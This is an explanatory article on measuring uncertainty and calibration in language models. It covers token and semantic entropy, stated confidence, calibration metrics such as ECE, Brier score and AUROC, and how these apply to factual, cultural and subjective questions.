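# Output Uncertainty as a Sign of Reliability in Language Models, from Factual to Cultural and Subjective Questions

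## Question types and the uncertainty signals in a model's output

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People now use these models to answer questions of every kind, but wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones. Researchers who study uncertainty estimation therefore look for signs in the output that an answer may be unreliable. The main signs are the probabilities the model computes as it produces text, the agreement among its answers when the same question is put to it several times, and the confidence rating it gives when prompted. If a sign works, a system can use it to decide when to withhold an answer, look the matter up, or pass the question to a person.

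Researchers have mostly tested uncertainty signals on trivia, mathematics and science questions, which have answer keys. But people also ask models about local customs, politics, the quality of a text or the taste of a dish. These questions may have no answer key, and a model's answers may vary because it lacks knowledge or because people differ. This makes calibration, the usual test of a confidence signal, harder to apply. A signal is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are correct, so testing it requires knowing which answers are correct.

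### How a model turns probabilities into an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose, for simplicity, that only three tokens can follow "The capital of Australia is": "Canberra" with probability 0.7, "Sydney" with 0.2 and "Melbourne" with 0.1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Someone who asks the same question twice may therefore get Canberra the first time and Sydney the second.

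Settings outside the model also affect which token is drawn. The best known is temperature, written T. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 Canberra's probability rises to 0.91, and the other two fall to 0.07 and 0.02. Other settings cut off unlikely tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled at temperature 1 but limited each draw to the 50 most likely tokens and to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example, the second limit would remove Melbourne. Repeated answers therefore reflect the model's probabilities with some unlikely tokens left out, and figures from studies with different settings are not directly comparable.

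A model's probabilities come from training, which usually has two stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. In post-training, they use instructions, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Post-training also changes the probabilities, so a finding about the base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

### Token-level entropy, sequence probability and perplexity

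Entropy is a standard measure of how widely a set of probabilities spreads. For the next token it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. In the example, Canberra contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25, Sydney 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.32 and Melbourne 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23, which makes 0.80. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm; with logarithms to base 2 the same spread comes to 1.16 bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. For three tokens it peaks at ln 3, or 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. Temperature matters here too: at T = 0.5 the figure drops from 0.80 to 0.35, although the model has learned nothing new.

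An answer usually runs over several tokens, and the simplest summary is mean token entropy, the average of H over all positions. Sequence probability looks only at the tokens that actually came up. It is the product of their probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36. Products of this kind shrink as answers grow. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 and twenty give 0.12, though no single token in the longer answer was less likely than any in the shorter one. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead of adding them up, a step that Farquhar and colleagues also took while noting that it has little theoretical justification. Perplexity is the same average in another form:

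perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is now the probability of the token at position i. For the answer with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 it is 1.41, which corresponds to a choice among about 1.4 equally likely tokens at each step.

Token-level measures have two weaknesses. First, averaging over a sentence can dilute uncertainty about the answer. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word carries the answer. If each word is one token, and the last has an entropy of 0.80 while the five before it have zero entropy, the mean is 0.13. Second, token entropy reflects uncertainty about wording as well as content. A model that puts half its probability on "Canberra" and half on "It's Canberra" has considerable entropy at the first token, even though both responses give the same answer.

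### Semantic entropy, step by step

Answer-level entropy applies the same formula to whole answers. This is easy for a multiple-choice question, which can be asked many times while counting how often the model picks each letter. Free text needs an extra step because the same answer can be worded in different ways. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Farquhar and colleagues later developed the method further.

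The procedure begins by sampling several answers to the same question. Suppose ten runs of "What is the capital of Australia?" produce "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Australia's capital is Canberra" and "Sydney" twice each. Each of the five wordings has a share of 0.2, so the entropy over wordings is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which is the maximum for five wordings.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. One sentence entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. Each answer is read together with the question, because "Canberra" on its own is not a claim. A second language model checks for entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained for this task. When they labelled 300 answers by hand, they found that the model was right about whether answers had the same meaning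 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. In the example, the check produces two groups, Canberra and Sydney.

The last steps are to add up the probability in each group and take the entropy of the totals. The Canberra group totals 0.8 and the Sydney group 0.2, so the semantic entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats. More than two thirds of the apparent uncertainty came from differences in phrasing.

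There are two ways to get the group totals. If the token probabilities are available, each group's total is the sum of its wordings' sequence probabilities, rescaled so that the groups sum to one. Four Canberra wordings with probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 against one Sydney wording with 0.10 would again give 0.8 and 0.2. Without token probabilities, one counts the answers in each group, as in the example above. Farquhar and colleagues call the counting version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

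*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that discrete semantic entropy, which is calculated by counting how many sampled answers share each meaning, underestimates the true value at practical sample sizes. Small samples often miss rare answers. For example, an answer with a 5% chance of appearing on each draw is missing from about 60% of ten-answer samples. The entropy estimated from ten answers also cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whereas a question with a hundred equally likely answers has a true entropy of 4.61 nats. The shortfall is therefore largest on open questions where many answers are acceptable.

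Grouping answers by meaning also requires judgement about which differences matter. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a test question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate groups and the entropy was high, even though the distinction was probably irrelevant to the question. Opinions should be even harder to group, since it is not obvious whether "the tax is unfair" and "the tax hits poor people hardest" express the same view.

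Long answers need more preparation because two biographies of the same person can differ without contradicting each other, as when one mentions family and the other career. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into separate factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

A low semantic entropy means only that the answers agree. If all ten runs had produced Sydney, the entropy would have been zero. The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random draw, and it does detect a good share of errors on factual questions. Semantic entropy also describes a question as a whole, not a particular reply. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language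 Models*, use "uncertainty" for the spread over possible answers and "confidence" for the support behind one of them. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.50 nats, while the confidence is 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney.

Token-level and answer-level measures of uncertainty can differ sharply. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters answering a four-way multiple-choice question. Its token entropy was 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an answer-level entropy of 1.92 bits. Mudgal concludes that token entropy fails to detect uncertainty in small models. The comparison is questionable, however, because a model that gives the letter D a probability above 0.999 should almost never produce another letter on a second draw. The two measurements probably did not use the same prompt or settings. The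 example does illustrate how much these numbers depend on how a researcher collects them.

### Stated confidence

The third kind of signal is stated confidence, a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes about its own answer when asked. Many papers call it verbalised confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers showed each model a question with its earlier answer and had it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Other papers ask for a percentage. Researchers can also grade the hedges in the answer itself, such as "probably" or "I think", without asking for a confidence rating. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats hedges and percentages as separate signals, on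 the grounds that people mostly express doubt in words and that models learn from what people write.

It is unclear whether all these requests measure the same thing, and evidence from small models suggests they may not. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put factual and mathematical questions to five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and elicited confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. If the formats measured the same thing, questions that ranked high on one should have ranked high on the others. Before running the tests, they set the minimum rank correlation at 0.60. The correlations were 0.13 between the number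 and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between the number and the choice to pass.

The models' choices to pass often conflicted with their stated confidence. Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 27% of those cases. The one base model in the study used almost only two of the five labels, the most certain and the least certain, which suggests that post-training contributes to graded statements of confidence. Larger models may well be more consistent, but prompt wording still affects the confidence that commercial systems state. When Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a warning to the prompt that the model had been overconfident in the past, all ten commercial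 models tested spread their stated confidence over a wider range.

Stated confidence also may not agree with the other signals. Across the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, its rank correlation with agreement among sampled answers and with signals from inside the network was only 0.09. A result about one kind of signal is therefore weak evidence about another, and the studies in later sections do not all use the same kind.

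### What each signal costs and what access it needs

The choice of signal often depends on what the model's owner lets users see. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, classify methods by the access they need and by how much computation they use relative to a single answer. The table follows their scheme.

| Signal | Access | Cost relative to one answer |
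|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, sequence probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | About the same |
| Semantic entropy from sequence probabilities | Token probabilities | One full answer per sample, plus checks of meaning |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text only | One full answer per sample, plus checks of meaning |
| Stated confidence | Text only | About the same |

Access to token probabilities has narrowed. Hsiao tracked the main commercial models released up to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five, and only in some configurations. Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro and withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. Entropy calculated over five candidates also leaves out the probability of all other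 tokens. As a result, much of the work on the strongest closed models has to rely on repeated sampling or stated confidence, while studies of token probabilities tend to use models with downloadable weights.

Sampling works with any model but takes more computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for semantic entropy at five to ten times that of a single answer, before adding the checks of meaning. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but a new answer needs a comparison with only one member of each existing group. In the Canberra example, ten comparisons are enough if the Canberra answers come first. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the number of samples. It estimates the entropy with a statistical model of the answers that have not yet appeared, and draws further samples only where the estimate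 is still imprecise. This matched the error detection of the original method with 59% of its samples. Kossen and colleagues instead train a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations during a single answer. The classifier removes nearly all the extra computation, but it requires access to those activations and performed worse than full sampling in their tests.

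### Types of question and what could count as the truth

To test any of these signals, a researcher must decide which answers count as good, and the criteria depend on the type of question. Liu and colleagues describe this decision as a "correctness function" that takes a question and an answer and returns a verdict. They point out that some tasks, such as summarising, have no single correct output.

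The factual question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one correct answer. An evaluator can check responses against an answer key, and the only difficulty is recognising the right answer in different wordings. Nearly all the methods described above were developed on questions like this one.

Other questions are just as factual but have several valid answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a request for an example of a programming language. Python and Java are both correct, so the truth is a set of answers. Such questions are still clear, and *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) has a separate category for clear requests that allow diverse but compatible answers, such as requests for advice or lists, which need no clarification. By contrast, "What is the capital of this country?", an example from Liu and colleagues, is ambiguous because nobody can answer it without knowing which country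 the speaker means. When a clear question has several valid answers, the full set is often too long to write down, and a grader then has to judge each answer on its merits.

Local and cultural questions have answers that depend on a particular community or are known mainly within it. For example, the answer to "In which month does the school year begin?" is April in Japan and September in France. Once the question names the place, it usually has a correct answer, and local records and residents are the natural sources for it. These sources can be hard to reach, and an answer key that outsiders compile from well-known reference works may repeat the gaps and errors in the model's training text. A cultural topic alone does not put a question in this group. For example, one of the trivia questions in Farquhar and colleagues asks which European country has fado as its national music, and the sampled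 answers all named Portugal.

Questions about opinions and values, such as "Should voting be compulsory?", have no correct answer on which all informed people would agree. One possible standard is that the model should not commit itself. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, includes questions of aesthetic, emotional and value judgement to test whether a model takes a fixed stance where no universal answer exists. Another standard is a survey's response distribution, the share of people who choose each answer, which a researcher can compare with the probabilities the model gives those answers. If 60% of people in a country favour compulsory voting, the model would match the survey by giving that answer a probability of 60%. But somebody still has to choose the population, and a survey cannot settle whether an assistant ought to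 mirror the public. Rewording can also turn a value question into a factual one, such as "What share of Australians support compulsory voting?", which is about opinion but can be answered incorrectly.

Judgements that raters dispute lie between fact and opinion. The question "Does this summary capture the important content of the article?" has better and worse answers, but careful people disagree on them. Hsiao uses a collection of summaries that experts scored on several qualities, and reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.80 for whether a summary was faithful to its source, 0.55 for whether it read as a coherent paragraph and 0.40 for whether it was relevant. Because the same trained experts rated all three qualities, Hsiao attributes the differences to the subjectivity of the task rather than to careless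 rating. The correct answer to such a question could be defined as the majority verdict, the average score or the full spread of scores. The choice can change the conclusions about a model, and the spread is only a rough estimate with the three to five raters per item that are common in practice.

Finally, some questions concern experience, such as "How bitter does black coffee taste, on a scale from 0 to 10?" The best available truth is what people report after tasting it. Two people can give different numbers without either being mistaken, so a sensible target includes both the average and the spread of the reports. The reports are imperfect because people may use the same scale differently, so different numbers may not reflect different sensations.

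### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers call the two sources of spread in these examples epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and better knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the matter itself, as when several answers are valid or people differ. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, the toss of a fair coin, where no further training would justify a forecast other than 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model trained mainly on English that faces a language with little written material. Training on more text in that language would reduce the uncertainty.

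Lin and colleagues set out the usual formula for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which uses a collection of models that are all plausible given the training data. The entropy of the models' averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models, which is the aleatoric part, plus a term for the disagreement among them, which is the epistemic part. If two models both give heads a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, the averaged prediction and the total are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

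The formula is of limited practical help because people generally use one model, not a collection. With a single model the disagreement term is zero by construction, and as Lin and colleagues point out, the whole entropy then counts as aleatoric even when it comes from missing knowledge. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as using small ensembles or adding different clarifications to an ambiguous question to see how much of the disagreement they explain.

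The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also not fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so whether the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the analysis treats as knowable. *Position* (2025), a position paper on uncertainty in AI agents, argues that published definitions contradict each other even in simple cases. If exactly two models remain possible and each predicts a different outcome with certainty, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under a definition based on disagreement, but close to zero under one based on how many models remain possible. The simple version of the distinction is still useful for sorting questions if one states what the model could have known.

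Both kinds of uncertainty can be present in an answer to an opinion question. People differ over compulsory voting, and a model may also have a poor idea of how they differ. Entropy alone cannot distinguish the two. If ten answers about Australia's capital split eight to two between Canberra and Sydney, their semantic entropy is 0.50 nats, and the split points to a gap in knowledge. Ten answers on compulsory voting with eight in favour have the same entropy, but they would accurately describe opinion in a country where 80% of people support it.

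## How calibration is measured

In a calibrated signal, confidence matches the share of correct answers. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | confidence = p) = p

for every confidence p that occurs. A single answer cannot show whether a confidence of 70% was appropriate, because the answer is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore test calibration over many answers, and for each one they need a confidence between 0 and 1 and a label of correct or incorrect.

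### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 42 of them (70%) are correct. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 20 of them (50%) are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for groups of answers like these. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Here both points lie below it, so the model is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would show underconfidence.

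Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) |aᵢ − cᵢ|

where N is the total number of answers and bin i holds nᵢ answers with accuracy aᵢ and average confidence cᵢ. In the example this gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, so confidence misses accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, and an underconfident model could have the same score.

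### How the bins affect the result

Most studies use 10 to 20 bins of equal width, which would keep the two groups in the example apart. Merging them into one bin would leave the ECE at 0.16 (average confidence of 0.78 minus accuracy of 0.62), because the model is overconfident in both groups. But suppose 36 of the 40 less confident answers (90%) had been correct. With two bins, the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24. With one bin, it would be zero, because overconfidence in one group would cancel underconfidence in the other, making average confidence and accuracy both 0.78. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that because of this cancellation a lower ECE may not mean better calibration.

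Very small bins cause the opposite error. If a perfectly calibrated model is about 90% confident in every answer and each answer has its own bin, the accuracy of each bin is either 1 or 0. The gap is then about 0.1 for a correct answer and 0.9 for a wrong one. The average gap is about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although the model has no calibration error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed that this problem also occurs at ordinary settings. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins each time, and the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. The best number of bins grew with the number of predictions.

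Adaptive binning sets the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of answers. This helps when confidence clusters at the top of the scale. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, 87% of the stated confidences were 90 or higher, so ten equal-width bins would have put most of them in the last bin. Nixon and colleagues found that rankings of recalibration methods changed less with the number of bins when the bins were adaptive, and Roelofs and colleagues found that adaptive bins brought the measured error closer to the true error. Both studies used image classifiers, whose probabilities vary continuously, but language models tend to state round numbers. If half the answers have a stated confidence of exactly 95%, any way of dividing them between bins is arbitrary.

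### Calibration and discrimination

The model in the example is right 62% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 62%, its ECE would be zero, but users could not tell which answers to trust. The model would lack discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers therefore report other measures alongside ECE.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

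Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is now the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer with 90% confidence costs 0.81 and a correct one 0.01, and the example as a whole comes to 0.254. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to split the score into parts. Calibration error adds 0.028, separating easier from harder answers earns back 0.010, and the remaining 0.236 depends only on overall accuracy. The model that always states 62% scores 0.236, which is better than the example model, because the overconfidence costs more than the small amount of discrimination is worth. Correcting the two confidence levels to 70% and 50% would lower the score to 0.226, the best of the three.

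AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 840 of them and ties in 1,156, so AUROC is (840 + 578)/2,356 = 0.60. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, since it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

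The prediction rejection ratio also depends only on order. The researcher discards the least certain answers first, tracks the average quality of the rest, and takes the area A under the resulting curve. The ratio compares A with the area R for discarding at random and the area O for an ideal order that discards the worst answers first:

PRR = (A − R) / (O − R)

In the example, A is 0.68, R is 0.62 and O is 0.92, which gives about 0.21. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, prefer this measure because it also works with graded quality, such as that of a translation. AUROC would require a cut-off between good and bad translations, which they say researchers have set quite arbitrarily.

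| Measure | Question | Example model | Model that always states 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Do the confidence figures match the accuracy? | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score | How close is each confidence to the outcome? | 0.254 | 0.236 |
| AUROC | Do correct answers rank above wrong ones? | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | How much does discarding uncertain answers help, compared with an ideal order? | 0.21 | 0 |

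A signal can have a high AUROC even if it ignores which answer the model gave. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. A signal based only on a question's difficulty, which gave all ten answers the same confidence, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Semantic entropy also gives one score per question, so it can't distinguish between answers to the same question either.

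### Turning entropy into a confidence

AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio can use entropy directly, with low entropy counting as high confidence. ECE and the Brier score require a probability between 0 and 1, which entropy is not. For instance, the semantic entropy of 0.50 nats in the Canberra example does not by itself give the chance that an answer is correct.

Vashurin and colleagues fit the conversion on a separate set of answers whose quality they have already measured. The simplest methods stretch the observed range of entropies onto a scale from 0 to 1, or use each entropy's rank within that set. The results look like probabilities but aren't based on the measured quality. A better method groups the answers by entropy and uses each group's average quality as the confidence. If 65% of the answers with an entropy near 0.50 were correct, a new answer with that entropy gets a confidence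 of 0.65. Another option, isotonic regression, fits a curve on which confidence never rises as entropy rises, which preserves the order of the answers. Both methods based on measured quality gave better-calibrated figures than simple rescaling for almost all the signals tested.

A converted entropy is therefore only as well calibrated as the fitted curve, and fitting the curve requires labelled answers to similar questions. These are easy to collect for trivia, but a question such as whether voting should be compulsory has no correct answer. The share of sampled answers that agree, such as the 0.8 for Canberra, requires no fitting, but 80% agreement need not mean 80% accuracy.

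### Who decides what is correct

For multiple-choice questions, an answer key determines whether each answer is labeled correct. Free-text answers also need a rule for comparing them with the key. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Scores based on shared words are more lenient, but Vashurin and colleagues point out that an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not" would score highly.

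Human graders can handle such cases, but they are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a second language model as a judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared several grading methods with human labels for 450 answers, each labelled by four people. Language-model judges agreed best with the human labels, while most scores based on shared words or on numerical representations of text agreed poorly. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers per dataset and found that the automatic graders were adequate for short answers, but that long answers were much harder to judge.

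Judges may also be less reliable outside English. Vashurin and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on claims in biographies with human labels, and the two agreed on 98% of English claims and 89% of Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. The comparison is rough because the samples had only 97 to 275 claims and came from different models, but it is a reason to be cautious about grading local and cultural questions automatically.

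Grading errors distort measured calibration. Suppose a model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and a judge mislabels one answer in ten at random. The measured accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the model looks overconfident by 8 points. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), random errors affect all uncertainty methods equally if the sample is large enough, but systematic errors can favour some methods over others. A researcher could raise a method's ranking by choosing a grading rule that favours it. Answer length is one source of systematic bias. Lin and colleagues note that a signal tied to length, such as sequence probability, can seem to predict errors merely because correctness also varies with length.

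Grading rules also reflect choices about what counts as a good answer. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* had to mark "X or Y" as incorrect unless both were right, so a model lost credit for expressing doubt by naming two possibilities. Some researchers argue that ECE is invalid where informed people disagree, and opinion studies instead use distances between response distributions.

### How much the results depend on procedure

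The way a researcher measures a model's confidence can change the calibration result, even when the answers and labels stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on all 20 combinations of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and four sets of questions. Each model gave a short guess and stated the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then computed the average probability of the tokens in that same guess after different prompts, including the bare question followed by "Answer:" and the original prompt that had produced the guess.

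Token probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence, which did not change, had an AUROC of 0.70, so on average it looked better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. ECE for token probability was about 0.31 both times, but the scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

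Kim and Kang also compared the two signals within each combination. After the bare question, their ECEs differed by 0.304 on average, and switching to the original prompt changed that difference by 0.287. Counting only clear reversals, the switch changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE and in 8 under AUROC. The effect was at least as large in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Any choice of 5 to 50 bins gave 8 reversals under ECE.

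Most of the improvement in ranking came from changes to the instructions, especially telling the model to give only a short guess, while asking for a probability had almost no effect. A plausible explanation is that the model is likely to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word guess gets a low probability even when the model is confident in the answer. When the models had to answer with a letter from a list, the average shift in AUROC was only 0.04, which fits this explanation.

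Conversion curves did not carry over between prompts either. With a curve fitted for the same prompt, the Brier score was 0.17 to 0.20. Using an isotonic curve fitted for the other prompt raised the score by 0.12 to 0.15. A company that changes its prompt would have to calibrate the signal again.

Stated confidence also has problems. Kim and Kang put answers in the prompt and had the model state its confidence in each. On trivia questions, confidence was 0.11 higher for the reference form of a correct answer than for another accepted form. Across all the questions, it was only 0.06 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one, and the two were equal in 46% of pairs.

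Xia and colleagues changed the wording more systematically. They tested nine models on 4,000 factual questions, using ten versions of the instruction to answer and seven versions of the request for a confidence level. The seven requests varied in their scale, their key word and whether they asked for a number or a phrase. In one case, GPT-4o's stated confidence in an answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

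The researchers measured robustness as one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across prompts. To measure sensitivity, they sampled ten answers per question and compared how much confidence differs between answers with different meanings and between answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity is the extent to which the first difference is larger. The table gives averages over the nine models. "P(True)" is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The trained classifier is a separate small model that predicts correctness from the question and answer.

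| Signal | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.287 | 0.729 | 0.916 | 0.194 |
| Rescaled sequence probability | 0.239 | 0.766 | 0.984 | 0.045 |
| Stated confidence | 0.382 | 0.629 | 0.904 | 0.065 |
| P(True) | 0.276 | 0.774 | 0.939 | 0.229 |
| Trained classifier | 0.211 | 0.754 | 0.987 | 0.072 |
| Random numbers | 0.337 | 0.489 | 0.728 | 0.091 |

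No signal was best on every measure. The trained classifier had the best Brier score but responded less to a change of meaning than random numbers did. Stated confidence ranked answers better than random numbers but had a worse Brier score, which suggests overconfidence. Part of the trade-off between robustness and sensitivity comes from how they are measured. Both measures use absolute differences in confidence, so squeezing all scores into a narrow range, as rescaling does to sequence probability, raises robustness and lowers sensitivity. Xia and colleagues left out methods based on repeated sampling, so the results do not cover semantic entropy.

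### Should every evaluation report calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that every evaluation should measure calibration as well as accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence drops on its wrong answers is more useful, but accuracy alone doesn't show the difference. They reviewed public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although OpenAI had reported calibration for GPT-4. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

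One proposal is for benchmarks and leaderboards to add a calibration score, and for reviewers of research papers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. Its supporters think this would take little extra work for multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests, where correctness labels already exist and a model can state its confidence. They also note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for the score end up rewarding confident guesses.

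The main practical objection to a single calibration column is that it would be hard to interpret. Token probabilities are unavailable for several leading commercial models, and stated confidence varies with the wording of the request. ECE would also be a poor target on its own, because a developer could lower it by training a model to state its average accuracy every time. Kim and Kang suggest reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE, together with the full prompt, grading rule, bins and statistical uncertainty. This is more work than adding a column, but readers could not compare two models' scores without these details.

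Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking measures less useful than calibration once a model is in use, but this depends on the decision. A service that passes its least certain tenth of answers to a person needs only a good ranking, while a rule such as "answer only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds" requires probabilities that match how often answers are correct.

The proposal is also hardest to apply to open-ended text, because when many answers are valid, there is no single target to measure the probability of. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that researchers have not yet agreed on how to define confidence or correctness here. They want reporting to begin where labels exist while that research continues. In the short term, this would produce many more calibration scores for questions with answer keys and few for cultural or subjective ones.

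## Tests on factual questions with one right answer

On factual questions with an answer key, researchers can check whether a signal showed more uncertainty for the wrong answers. Agreement among repeated answers has done best in many of these tests, but results vary with answer length, subject and question difficulty.

### The first semantic entropy experiments

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion parameters. They took about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which has trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, and CoQA, which has questions about a passage that the models could read. They sampled ten answers per question and counted an answer as correct if it shared enough wording with the reference answer.

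The largest model got 51% of the TriviaQA questions and 82% of the CoQA questions right. Semantic entropy predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where 0.5 is chance. It did better than entropy over wordings, the overlap in wording between answers, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.9 different answers when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, and counting the different answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA the averages were closer, at 1.8 and 1.3, and counting had an AUROC of 0.66.

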